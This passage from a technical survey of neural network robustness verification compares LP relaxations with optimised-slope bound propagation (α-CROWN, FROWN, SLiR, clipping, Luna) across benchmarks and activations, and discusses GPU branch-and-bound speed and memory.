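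ADV-MLP-A has only one hidden layer, so its intermediate bounds are already exact and LP-LAST and LP-ALL are the same procedure. This isolates the effect of the output slopes. The best output slopes would reduce the certified error from 67.50% to 60.14%, which is still almost twice the exact solver's figure.

The gap is much smaller for LPD-MLP-B. The exact solver finished on this network and found a robust error of 14.45%, less than 3 points below LP-ALL's bound. Training had penalised a loose LP-GREEDY bound, which favours weights for which the relaxation is tight. Stronger training of this kind lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The version trained and tested at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39.22% of them, although LP-ALL's bound of 60.17% on its robust error is very close to the exact value of 59.85%. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not matter if the goal is to train a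 network that can be certified. It matters more when verifying a network whose training cannot be changed.

Their other experiment includes LP-LAST. For each of ten images it searches for the largest ε at which a procedure can still prove robustness, and an attack looks for the smallest ε at which the network fails. These are the averages for five networks, in units of 0.001:

| Network and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
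|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 100, ADV | 41.68 | 43.76 | 43.76 | 81.22 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500, ADV | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, NOR | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LPD | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ADV | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 |

The gap between LP-LAST and LP-ALL shows how far joint optimisation can improve on an LP that uses unoptimised intervals. It is about 30% on the network with nine hidden layers and too small to register on the one with two. A larger gap on the deeper network is plausible because loose intervals in early layers loosen all the later ones. On the nine-layer network, solving only the output LP exactly adds about 6% to LP-GREEDY's radius.

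Small differences in this table mean little, because the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In 12 of the study's 27 MNIST results, LP-LAST's gain is 5% to within rounding. The gap between the certified ε and the attack's ε is far larger. Over all the MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the attack's ε is 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Part of this gap may be due to the attack, since a better attack could find a smaller harmful change.

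### What does pass the ceiling

LP-ALL is the ceiling when each triangle describes one neuron using only its own z and each interval must hold over the whole input region. Methods that drop either restriction can give bounds above LP-ALL.

Adding constraints that link several neurons is one way to exceed the LP bound. In the example f = a − b, every run of the network has a = b, and so does every average of such runs. A convex relaxation of the two neurons together keeps that equation and gives the exact answer, 0.

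A relaxation can also cover a single neuron together with the weighted sum that produces z. For example, let ẑ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation uses only z = x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is ẑ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 this allows ẑ = 1, although the ReLU outputs 0. The tightest convex relaxation in terms of x₁ and x₂ replaces this line with two upper bounds, ẑ ≤ x₁ + 1 and ẑ ≤ x₂ + 1, whose average is the triangle's line. The second bound forces ẑ = 0 at the same point.

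Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive these inequalities for any number of inputs. There can be exponentially many, but their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of inputs to find the one that a given point violates most. They use the inequalities in an LP method, OptC2V, and in a backward-pass method, FastC2V, which replaces a neuron's upper line when it finds a violated inequality. The comparison below uses the 6×100 network and the first 1,000 MNIST test images, excluding those the network misclassifies. The plain LP method solves triangle LPs to bound every neuron, as LP-ALL does.

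| Method | Images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 s |
| triangle LP at every neuron | 201 | 50.5 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 s |

An attack failed on 842 images, so even OptC2V verifies only about half of the images that might be verifiable. FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LPs on six of the seven networks tested. FastC2V is a backward pass, so the ceiling must come from the triangle relaxation, not from propagating linear bounds backward.

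Semidefinite programs drop the first restriction in another way. They optimise over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, whose entries can stand for products of neurons' values. The solving time grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a semidefinite relaxation only to derive a better constant for the linear bounds in a backward pass, which adds one parameter per layer.

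SDP-CROWN is for ball-shaped input regions, where the sum of squared changes is limited. An ordinary backward pass chooses its lines as if each coordinate could reach its extreme independently of the others. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1, the usual upper lines give the linear lower bound −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.71. The triangle LP gives the same value. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71, which raises the minimum to about −1.41, the function's true minimum. For n neurons, the constant's magnitude can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

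On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image on average, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%, taking 47 seconds. An attack showed that at most 72.5% were verifiable. These figures are for input perturbations within a ball, not a box. Chiu and colleagues had also retrained all the networks so that their outputs could change only slowly with the input, which helps other methods too. On the same network, it was enough to limit how much each layer can stretch a change and multiply those limits together to verify 47.5% of the images.

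Their results also agree with the ceiling, which holds for balls as well as boxes. On the three networks where LP-ALL finished, α-CROWN never verified more images than LP-ALL. On one of these, CNN-C, both verified 24.5% of images, but α-CROWN took 5.8 seconds per image and LP-ALL about 0.3 hours.

Splitting drops the second restriction. Each subdomain has its own intervals and triangles, so the ceiling applies to each subdomain separately, and the lowest of their bounds can be higher than LP-ALL's bound for the whole region. On Chiu and colleagues' small fully connected MNIST network, LP-ALL verified 9% of the images and β-CROWN, which splits neurons, verified 36%. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% on the same network without splitting. A full semidefinite program verified 53%, one percentage point below the upper limit set by the attack, but took about 0.3 hours per image.

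## Does the correspondence hold for activations other than ReLU?

The equality proof uses little that is specific to the ReLU. It needs a convex curve below the activation that is the pointwise maximum of a family of lines, and a concave curve above it that is the pointwise minimum of another family. Any activation that is bounded on [l, u] has such curves, and for common activations the correspondence holds under the same containment condition. The main differences are that the relaxation is often no longer an LP and that both the lower and upper lines can have slopes to optimise.

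### Two curves in place of a triangle

For an activation σ on [l, u], the largest convex function that never exceeds σ equals, at each z, the highest value of any line that stays below σ on the whole interval. Likewise, the smallest concave function that never falls below σ equals the lowest value of any line that stays above it. Salman and colleagues prove in Proposition B.1 that the region between these two functions is the closed convex hull of the graph of σ, so no convex relaxation of the neuron by itself is tighter.

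For an unstable ReLU, the lower curve is max(0, z), the pointwise maximum of the lines αz, and the upper curve is a single chord. The absolute value also has a chord as its upper curve, and its lower lines αz can have any slope from −1 to 1, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes. For the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, the lower and upper curves each have two straight pieces, so there are free slopes both below and above, and the relaxation is still an LP. For tanh, each curve generally includes a stretch of tanh itself, which no finite set of linear constraints can reproduce. The minimum of the layerwise problem with these curves, called the convex value below, then replaces the LP value.

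For a given slope s, the highest valid lower line is sz + t(s), where

t(s) = minimum of σ(z) − sz over l ≤ z ≤ u.

The intercept of the lowest upper line is the maximum of the same expression. The layer-by-layer elimination then works almost as it did for ReLU. The sign of the backward coefficient A again determines which curve a neuron goes on, and either way the neuron's term is the maximum over s of a function that is linear in z. This function is concave in s, whereas the ReLU's was linear, but the minimax theorem still applies. The best upper and lower lines therefore give the convex value.

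### Choosing a line is choosing a dual variable

The dual shows the same thing. Return to the dual that keeps the exact activation equation, here ẑ = σ(z), and let m be the weight that the neuron passes back to its pre-activation. The neuron's term in the inner minimisation is

minimum of Aσ(z) − mz over l ≤ z ≤ u.

With s = m/A, this equals A times the intercept of the tightest line with slope s that bounds the activation from below if A is positive, or from above if A is negative. The slope is again a ratio of multipliers, and the inner minimisation sets the intercept so that the line touches the graph.

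Theorem 4.2 of Salman and colleagues covers ReLU and general activations, with the two curves in place of the triangle. Their proof uses the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which implies that the tightest lines of every slope determine the convex curve exactly. Together with strong duality, this proves Corollary 4.3, that the dual's best bound equals the optimal value of the convex relaxation for ReLU, step, ELU (a ReLU with an exponential negative side), sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling over disjoint windows.

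Theorem 4.2 requires each layer to be non-interactive, meaning that no two outputs of the nonlinear layer depend on the same input. Any activation that acts on each neuron separately satisfies this, but max pooling with overlapping windows does not. Without this condition, using separate curves for each output can lose a relation between outputs. Suppose one layer takes x in [−1, 1] and returns a and b, the two copies of ReLU(x) from the earlier example. The dual with the exact equations gives a − b ≥ 0 because it evaluates both copies at the same x, while separate curves give a lower bound of −0.5. In the usual notation, a linear layer first copies x into two pre-activations, so the nonlinear layer is non-interactive and both methods give −0.5.

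The theorem also allows slopes that do not belong to any of the tightest lines, which matter when the containment condition fails. In the earlier network with f = −ReLU(a − b) and bounds of ±0.1 on a − b, the best lower bound from the chord was −0.30, while the LP gave −0.1. The flat line ẑ ≤ 0.1 is also a valid upper line, and using it gives f ≥ −0.1. Allowing every slope on both sides therefore removes the need for containment, except at neurons whose coefficient A is zero, where m/A is undefined.

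### One sigmoid interval

Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the sigmoid, with z in [−2, 2], where it rises from 0.119 to 0.881. The sigmoid is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right. Its lower curve follows the sigmoid from z = −2 to about z = −0.92, then follows the tangent at that point to the right endpoint, (2, 0.881).

The tightest lower lines are therefore the tangents at points d between −2 and −0.92, with slopes from 0.105 to 0.204. A tangent at a point further right would cross the sigmoid before z = 2, so it would not be a valid lower bound. By symmetry, the tightest upper lines are the tangents at points from 0.92 to 2.

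For the output F = σ(x) − cx with x in [−2, 2], replacing σ(x) with the tangent sx + t gives F ≥ t − 2|s − c|. The best tangent maximises this lower bound.

| Lower line | Bound, c = 0.05 | Bound, c = 0.15 | Bound, c = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tangent at −2: 0.105x + 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.239 | −0.061 |
| tangent at −1.5: 0.149x + 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.404 | 0.104 |
| tangent at −0.92: 0.204x + 0.473 | 0.165 | 0.365 | 0.281 |
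| convex value | 0.219 | 0.407 | 0.281 |
| location of the relaxed optimum | x = −2 | x = −1.49 | x = 2 |

For c = 0.05 the relaxed optimum is at the left end, and the tangent there is best. For c = 0.30 the optimum is at the right end, and the best line is the tangent at −0.92, which meets the sigmoid at that end. For c = 0.15 the best line is the tangent at −1.49, whose slope of 0.15 cancels the x terms. In general, the best slope is a slope of the curve at the relaxed optimum. A ReLU's lower curve has only the slopes 0 and 1 away from its corner. The sigmoid's slope changes continuously, so moving its optimum slightly usually changes the best line too.

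On some intervals, only one of the two bounding lines has an adjustable slope. On [−1, 3], even the tangent at −1 would reach 1.06 at z = 3, above the sigmoid's 0.95, so the lower curve is the chord and only the upper line's slope can be chosen. On an interval entirely to the left of 0, the upper curve is the chord and every tangent is a valid lower line.

For a sigmoid, unlike a ReLU, the interval also affects neurons with a positive coefficient. Widening the interval from [−2, 2] to [−6, 6] reduces the lower curve at z = 0 from 0.47 to 0.34. Re-optimising intermediate bounds can therefore improve both sides of a sigmoid's relaxation.

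### Searching over tangents

In FROWN, Lyu and colleagues search this family by optimising the tangent point with gradient descent, keeping it within a range computed from l and u. The table gives average certified radii for their sigmoid networks with box input regions. Their LP here bounds each sigmoid with at most three lines above and three below.

| Sigmoid network | CROWN | FROWN | LP with a few lines |
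|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, 4 × 20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 0.1388 |
| Drive, 8 × 20 | 0.0858 | 0.1618 | 0.1626 |
| Drive, 12 × 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 |
| MNIST, 5 × 20 | 0.0153 | 0.0174 | 0.0170 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 0.0153 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 |

FROWN improves on CROWN by 14% to 93%, compared with 6% to 31% on ReLU networks of the same sizes. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 2,048 neurons, the gain is 38% with sigmoids and 9% with ReLUs. Larger gains are plausible when both the upper and lower bounding lines can be tuned.

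FROWN also beats the LP on five of these six networks, although it trailed the LP on all six ReLU networks. The ReLU LP contained the full triangle, but an LP with only a few lines cannot reproduce a sigmoid's curves. In the worked example with c = 0.15, an LP that has only the tangents at −2 and −0.92 gives 0.394, while a single tuned tangent gives 0.407. Adding the tangent at −1.5 to the LP closes almost all of this gap. Missing lines may not explain the whole difference in the table. When Lyu and colleagues measured perturbations of the 5 × 100 network by Euclidean distance, the LP's radius was 23% below even CROWN's. The solver failures or sampling noise that may affect their ReLU results could therefore matter here too.

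*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) chooses fixed lines by their effect on the whole network and reports certified bounds up to 251% larger in cases where it can prove those lines are tightest. However, fixed lines cannot adjust when a change of objective moves the optimum of the relaxation.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, optimise the slope directly. The slope s determines the tangent point,

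d = ±arcosh(1/(2s) − 1),

with the minus sign for lower lines and the plus sign for upper lines. For s = 0.15 this gives d = −1.49, as in the example. The intercept is then σ(d) − sd, which is differentiable in s. Their method, α-sig, computes the slope limits for each neuron in advance and clips the slopes to them after each gradient step. It also rechecks the signs of the backward coefficients at each step, because new slopes can change whether a neuron needs its upper or lower line.

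They compared α-sig with α-CROWN on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers, running each method for 300 iterations. In the experiment with the same weight distribution throughout, α-sig's bounds were 0.1% to 1.3% tighter on every network with at least 50 neurons per layer. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter. α-sig was 8 to 360 times faster on average, depending on network size.

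The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tangents, because α-sig took its intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic. Where α-sig did worse than α-CROWN, Chevalier and colleagues attribute the difference to α-CROWN's better intermediate bounds. The best line for a wide interval can be worse than a mediocre line for a narrow one, so their result does not show how much tunable tangents would help if the intervals were the same.

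### General activations, and lines left out

For other activations, working out the valid tangents by hand is laborious. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called SLiR, which takes any slope and computes the intercept that makes the line valid. This is the same calculation as the dual's inner minimisation. For sigmoid, tanh and ELU, it only requires checking the interval's ends and the few points where the activation's slope equals the chosen one. For activations with no formula for those points, SLiR first encloses the activation between two piecewise linear functions and then computes the intercept from those instead. The enclosure makes the bounds somewhat looser, but SLiR builds it only once, before the gradient steps.

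SLiR restricts slopes to those of the two convex-hull curves. Kern and colleagues prove that any steeper or flatter line can be replaced by one with a slope at the limit, which is tighter throughout the interior of [l, u]. Under the containment condition, a larger search space therefore cannot raise the best possible bound, although Lyu and colleagues had expected it to give tighter bounds. In Kern and colleagues' tests, a wider slope range led to significantly fewer verified images because the optimisation worked less well.

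On two networks, each with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR with exact shifting verified more images than α-CROWN before optimisation (29 against 27 with sigmoid, 16 against 10 with tanh) but almost the same number afterwards (33 each with sigmoid, 21 against 20 with tanh). *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its new relaxation was much tighter than α-CROWN's before optimisation, but the difference afterwards was minimal. This is expected when two methods search nearly the same family of lines.

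The results differ much more for activations that α-CROWN has to build from simpler operations. The table shows how many of 100 images were verified after optimisation on convolutional MNIST networks. Swish, Mish and LiSHT are smooth activations, with formulas as shown. The second column counts the images on which an attack failed.

| Activation | Attack failed | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
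| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish, x·σ(x) | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 95 | 9 | 86 |

Such a decomposition can make the bound much looser. Li and colleagues bound a product with McCormick envelopes, two planes below it and two above. Any weighted average of the planes on one side is also a valid bound. Suppose a verifier treats LiSHT on [−1, 1] as the product of x and y = tanh(x), with y in [−0.76, 0.76]. The two lower planes are 0.76x + y − 0.76 and −0.76x − y − 0.76. Both equal −0.76 at x = y = 0, so no weighting of them can prove a lower bound above −0.76. The true minimum of x·tanh(x) is 0, and the flat lower bound ẑ ≥ 0 attains it. Tuning the weights finds the best bound for the decomposed relaxation, which can be far below the convex value of the original activation.

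The advantage is not universal. On the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, neither method verified any images. With GELU, SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN verified 14.

Some verifiers do not tune these lines at all. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) introduces Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN. Luna optimises slopes for ReLUs but supports sigmoids only in its plain CROWN mode, so its sigmoid bounds can stay below the convex value even when its intermediate bounds are as good as those of a verifier that tunes both sides.

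## What does the equivalence change in working verifiers?

Branch and bound may need bounds on thousands of subdomains, so computing each bound quickly matters as much as making it tight. Because slopes are dual variables in another form, a verifier can replace each LP solve with a few gradient steps on the slopes. Each step computes a backward pass and its gradient, both mostly matrix multiplications. All subdomains use the same network weights, so a GPU can process hundreds of them in one batch, each with its own slopes and splits.

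The verifier can also stop after any step, because the current slopes always give a valid lower bound, and it can finish as soon as that bound is positive. An LP solver that works on the primal problem can't stop early in this way, because the best point it has found so far has a value at or above the minimum and so gives no lower bound on the output. A solver that works on the dual can stop early, but general-purpose solvers still solve the LPs largely one at a time on a CPU.

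### How much faster than an LP solver?

Xu and colleagues tested the replacement on three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers: Base, Wide (6,244 ReLUs) and Deep (3,756 ReLUs, and four convolutional layers instead of two). In each task, the verifier had to prove that no small change to the pixels makes the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. Each method ran on one CPU core and one GPU, with a limit of one hour per task.

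The main baseline, BaBSR, solves an LP in each subdomain and uses a simple score to choose the next neuron to split. Xu and colleagues kept that score and changed the bounding method. GNN-online also solves LPs but chooses its splits with a trained graph neural network. The remaining method, from Bunel and co-authors, handles the dual one layer at a time, also on a GPU. Each cell gives the average time and the share of tasks that timed out.

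| Tasks | BaBSR (LP) | GNN-online (LP) | Bunel and co-authors | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522.5 s, 0% | 207.4 s, 0% | 15.68 s, 0% | 11.86 s, 0% |
| Base, medium | 1335.4 s, 0% | 638.2 s, 0.4% | 51.88 s, 0.4% | 42.04 s, 0% |
| Base, hard | 2875.2 s, 35.2% | 1255.4 s, 15.6% | 627.96 s, 13.4% | 633.85 s, 13.0% |
| Wide | 3325.7 s, 50.3% | 1642.0 s, 19.0% | 510.55 s, 11.4% | 375.23 s, 8.5% |
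| Deep | 2855.2 s, 54.0% | 1845.7 s, 18.4% | 230.06 s, 4.4% | 81.55 s, 1.6% |

On Deep, the slope method is 35 times faster than BaBSR on average. The real speedup is probably larger, because the one-hour limit cut off more than half of BaBSR's runs. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the 1.6% of tasks that the slope method failed to finish account for about 70% of its average time.

On the easy Base tasks, the slope method is faster than BaBSR because it takes about 5 milliseconds per branch, while BaBSR takes about 0.9 seconds. The slope method finishes in 11.86 seconds and BaBSR in 522.5, even though the slope method visits 2,589 branches on average and BaBSR only 585. Some of the extra branches probably come from looser bounds, since the slope method takes at most ten gradient steps per batch and ignores the split constraints. Others may come from splitting up to 400 subdomains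 at once, including some that a one-at-a-time search would never have reached.

The difficulty labels don't simply favour either method. Lu and Kumar, who assembled the tasks, called a task easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400, and hard if it took longer. BaBSR has no timeouts on the easy and medium tasks because they defined those groups by its solving time.

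These comparisons mix three things: the quality of the bounds, the hardware and the batching. BaBSR's LPs ran on a CPU, one after another, with intermediate bounds that nobody had optimised. Xu and colleagues partly separated the three by switching off one component at a time:

| Method | Base, easy | Base, hard | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522.48 s | 2875.16 s | 2855.19 s |
| batches on the GPU, slopes not optimised | 587.10 s | 3013.57 s | 2998.50 s |
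| optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94.08 s | 1384.22 s | 287.33 s |
| optimised slopes in batches | 11.86 s | 633.85 s | 81.55 s |

A GPU and large batches don't help if the slopes stay at their preset values, because the bounds are then too loose to verify many subdomains. Optimising the slopes without batching speeds up verification by a factor of 2 to 10 on these tasks, and batching adds a further factor of 2 to 8. Xu and colleagues report that their method was significantly faster than BaBSR even on a single CPU core, although eight cores were still much slower than one core with a GPU.

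Optimised slopes approach the LP value for given intermediate bounds with little computation, and they also improve those bounds. The ablation does not show how much each effect contributes. Measuring this would require a verifier that solves an LP in every subdomain using the optimised intermediate bounds.

Bunel and co-authors' method doesn't use slopes, but it is nearly as fast as the slope-based method on Base and 2.8 times slower on Deep. Much of the gain over BaBSR therefore seems to come from solving the dual on a GPU, whichever form of the dual is used. The advantage specific to slopes is clearest on Deep.

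### The reason given in 2021

In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the organisers run entrants' verifiers on common benchmarks. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) includes a description of each tool by its developers. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN's treatment of splits, wrote that α-CROWN "can exceed the power of a typical LP verifier" when it jointly optimises intermediate bounds, "so we do not use a LP solver to tighten bounds".

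The claim holds if the "typical" LP is built on unoptimised intervals, which is LP-LAST. But the remark follows a passage on tightening intermediate bounds, and applying an LP solver to every hidden neuron in turn would be LP-ALL, whose bounds no choice of slopes can tighten further. The advantage of α-CROWN over LP-ALL must be that it can get close to the same bounds with far less computation.

On networks where mixed integer programming was fast enough, the team used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to compute the tightest possible intermediate bounds, which slope optimisation cannot do. Gurobi handled as many neurons as the time allowed, and α-CROWN then bounded the rest on the GPU. Four of the tool's nine benchmarks required a Gurobi licence.

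Bak and colleagues' report lists an external solver for seven of its twelve tools and none for the other five. OVAL, one of those five, came from a separate group at Oxford and used β-CROWN for most bounds and a tighter relaxation for harder properties.

α,β-CROWN has done well since. In slides for a later paper, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, list it as the overall winner of every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. According to LeCates and Wu, the top two tools in both 2024 and 2025 were α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and both compute their bounds with the same Python library, auto_LiRPA. The rankings are weak evidence about slopes in particular, because a competition score also depends on the search for counterexamples, the choice of splits and any added constraints.

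### Which bounds do current verifiers optimise?

Li and colleagues describe the current α,β-CROWN pipeline as having three stages. The verifier first runs an attack to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it runs bound propagation on the whole input region. If that is inconclusive, it begins branch and bound, starting from the intermediate bounds computed in the second stage.

Verifiers use joint optimisation mainly in the second stage. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) write in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations compute the intermediate bounds once at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then leave them fixed. During branch and bound, the verifiers optimise only the final layer's bound, through its slopes and the multipliers β for the splits. Updating the bounds of every hidden neuron in every subdomain is possible in theory, but they judge that it would take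 too much computation, since hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

Before the search begins, optimising the slopes can give tighter bounds than an LP on CROWN's intervals. Once the search has begun and the intervals no longer change, the best bound in each subdomain is the value of an LP with those intervals and that subdomain's splits. If the initial intervals are loose, more gradient steps in the subdomains can't make up for it, so the search has to split more neurons.

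### Cheaper updates for intermediate bounds

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, updates intermediate bounds during the search without repeating the hidden passes. Each hidden pass produced a linear bound on a neuron in terms of the input, a·x + c, which the verifier can store. Within a subdomain, the verifier can restrict the input with extra linear constraints. A split z ≥ 0 implies one, because the stored upper bound on z must then be non-negative. The output pass gives another. The property is already proved wherever the output's linear lower bound is positive, so the verifier only needs to consider inputs where that bound is zero or negative.

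"Complete clipping" minimises the stored bound over the part of the box that satisfies such a constraint, g·x + h ≤ 0. For a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, the dual has a single multiplier β ≥ 0:

D(β) = (a + βg)·x̂ − Σ|aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

This function is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. Sorting the breakpoints makes it possible to find the exact maximum in O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time.

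"Relaxed clipping" takes less computation. It shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every input satisfying the constraint, using a closed formula for each coordinate, and then re-evaluates all stored bounds on the smaller box. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and the stored bound is −x₁ − x₂. Its minimum on the original box is −2. Under the constraint, both coordinates are at most 0, so relaxed clipping raises the minimum to 0. Complete clipping gives the exact minimum, which is 1.

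In the running example, where z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5, CROWN's stored bounds are x − 0.5 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.5, and the lower bound reaches its minimum of −1.5 at x = −1. Splitting the first neuron gives two subdomains. For x ≥ 0, the dual for the lower bound is D(β) = −0.5 − |1 − β|, whose maximum is −0.5. The interval for z₂ shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], and the best bound on F rises from −0.15 to 0.10. For x < 0, the stored lower bound still reaches −1.5 at x = −1 and the upper bound is still 0.5, so the interval for z₂ stays at [−1.5, 0.5] and the best bound on F stays at −0.15. Recomputing the hidden-layer bounds there would have used a = 0 and given the exact interval. Clipping can miss such improvements because it reuses the old lines on the smaller region.

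The saving is large, though. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that repeating the hidden passes can take 10 seconds per subdomain, while re-evaluating stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds. They also compared complete clipping with Gurobi on the same small problems. Their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001. The speedup of about 880 times applies only to the clipping step, not the whole verifier, and again compares a GPU routine with a general-purpose solver.

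On benchmarks where the search splits the input region, the effect on the number of subdomains was substantial:

| Benchmark | Subdomains, no clipping | Subdomains, relaxed | Subdomains, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

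Tighter intermediate bounds did not always save time. On nn4sys, complete clipping needed fewer subdomains than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. The number of verified properties rose by one on acasxu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks. On a harder control problem, a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping took about 22.

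Clipping also helped with larger image classifiers when the search split neurons. On the cifar100-2024 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 119 properties without clipping and 126 with it, out of at most 168 that could be true. On tinyimagenet-2024, the count rose from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. These runs used the same hardware, so the gains are more reliable than comparisons with other teams' published times, but they are small relative to the number of properties still unproved.

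### Luna's choices

Luna, the C++ implementation of α-CROWN, optimises the slopes of the hidden passes together with those of the output pass. It stores a separate set of slopes for each pass, labelled by the layer where the pass starts. The objective includes only the output bound. LeCates and Wu considered adding a reward for tight intermediate bounds, but decided against it because the two goals can conflict and the balance would need tuning for each network.

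The optimiser can therefore loosen an intermediate bound when this helps the output bound in the short run. LeCates and Wu were concerned that this looseness could spread and make more neurons unstable in later layers. Luna therefore keeps the tightest interval found so far for every neuron and uses it whenever the current slopes give a looser one. It computes the gradient as if it had not made this substitution, because otherwise the slopes behind a rejected bound would receive no gradient and could not recover.

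A tighter interval can lower a backward bound, but Luna's rule doesn't lower the best achievable bound. Luna gets all its intervals from its own bound propagation, so they meet the containment condition.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, using 20 iterations and the same learning rate for both. On a GPU, both tools finished every task, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times faster on average. Part of the difference is start-up time, which on tiny networks was 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. On the CPU, start-up time explains nearly all of the difference on benchmarks such as sat_relu (0.51 seconds for Luna against 5.13 for auto_LiRPA), but not on cifar100-2024 (45 seconds against 137).

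The bounds differed too, although both tools run α-CROWN. On the GPU, Luna's average output intervals were narrower on six benchmarks, equal on four and 0.05% wider on one. The largest difference was about 10%. For some collision-avoidance tasks, LeCates and Wu attribute the differences to the tools converging to different local optima. The bound after 20 steps therefore depends on implementation details that the duality theory doesn't cover, and at least one tool often stops before reaching the best slopes.

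### The memory that slopes take

A batched slope method must store every slope for every subdomain in the batch, whereas an LP solver needs memory for only one problem at a time. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) found that the slopes for an MNIST network took about 1.5 GB during branch and bound, roughly a thousand times the 1.5 MB taken by its weights. On a large CIFAR-100 network with about 95 MB of weights, the slopes took more than 4 GB in a run where α-CROWN proved the property before any split.

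Peak memory depends largely on the batch size. On the MNIST network, it was 212 MB with batches of 512 subdomains and 1,537 MB with batches of 4,096, an increase of roughly 0.37 MB per additional subdomain. When memory is limited, a verifier can use smaller batches, which use the GPU less efficiently, or fewer slopes, which may loosen the bounds.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs to save memory. For plain CROWN on wide networks, this cut peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. With optimised slopes in branch and bound, it saved no memory on the MNIST network, because each GPU still held all the slopes. They name dividing the slopes as the next step.

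### Where solvers remain

LP solvers are still used to check whether a combination of splits is possible at all, which a plain backward pass can't do. Xu and colleagues' verifier calls one only when its search has accumulated 12,000 unproved subdomains. It then solves an LP for each, using the optimised intermediate bounds. If the LP proves a subdomain or shows that it is empty, the verifier tries the parent next, since success there removes the whole branch below it. β-CROWN's multipliers reduce the need for this fallback.

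Integer programming is useful because it can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. In 2021 the α,β-CROWN team used it to improve intermediate bounds for bound propagation. According to the team's entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), α-CROWN also supplied tight intermediate bounds to an integer program that verified smaller networks. Tight bounds help such a program because a neuron that they show to be stable needs no integer variable.

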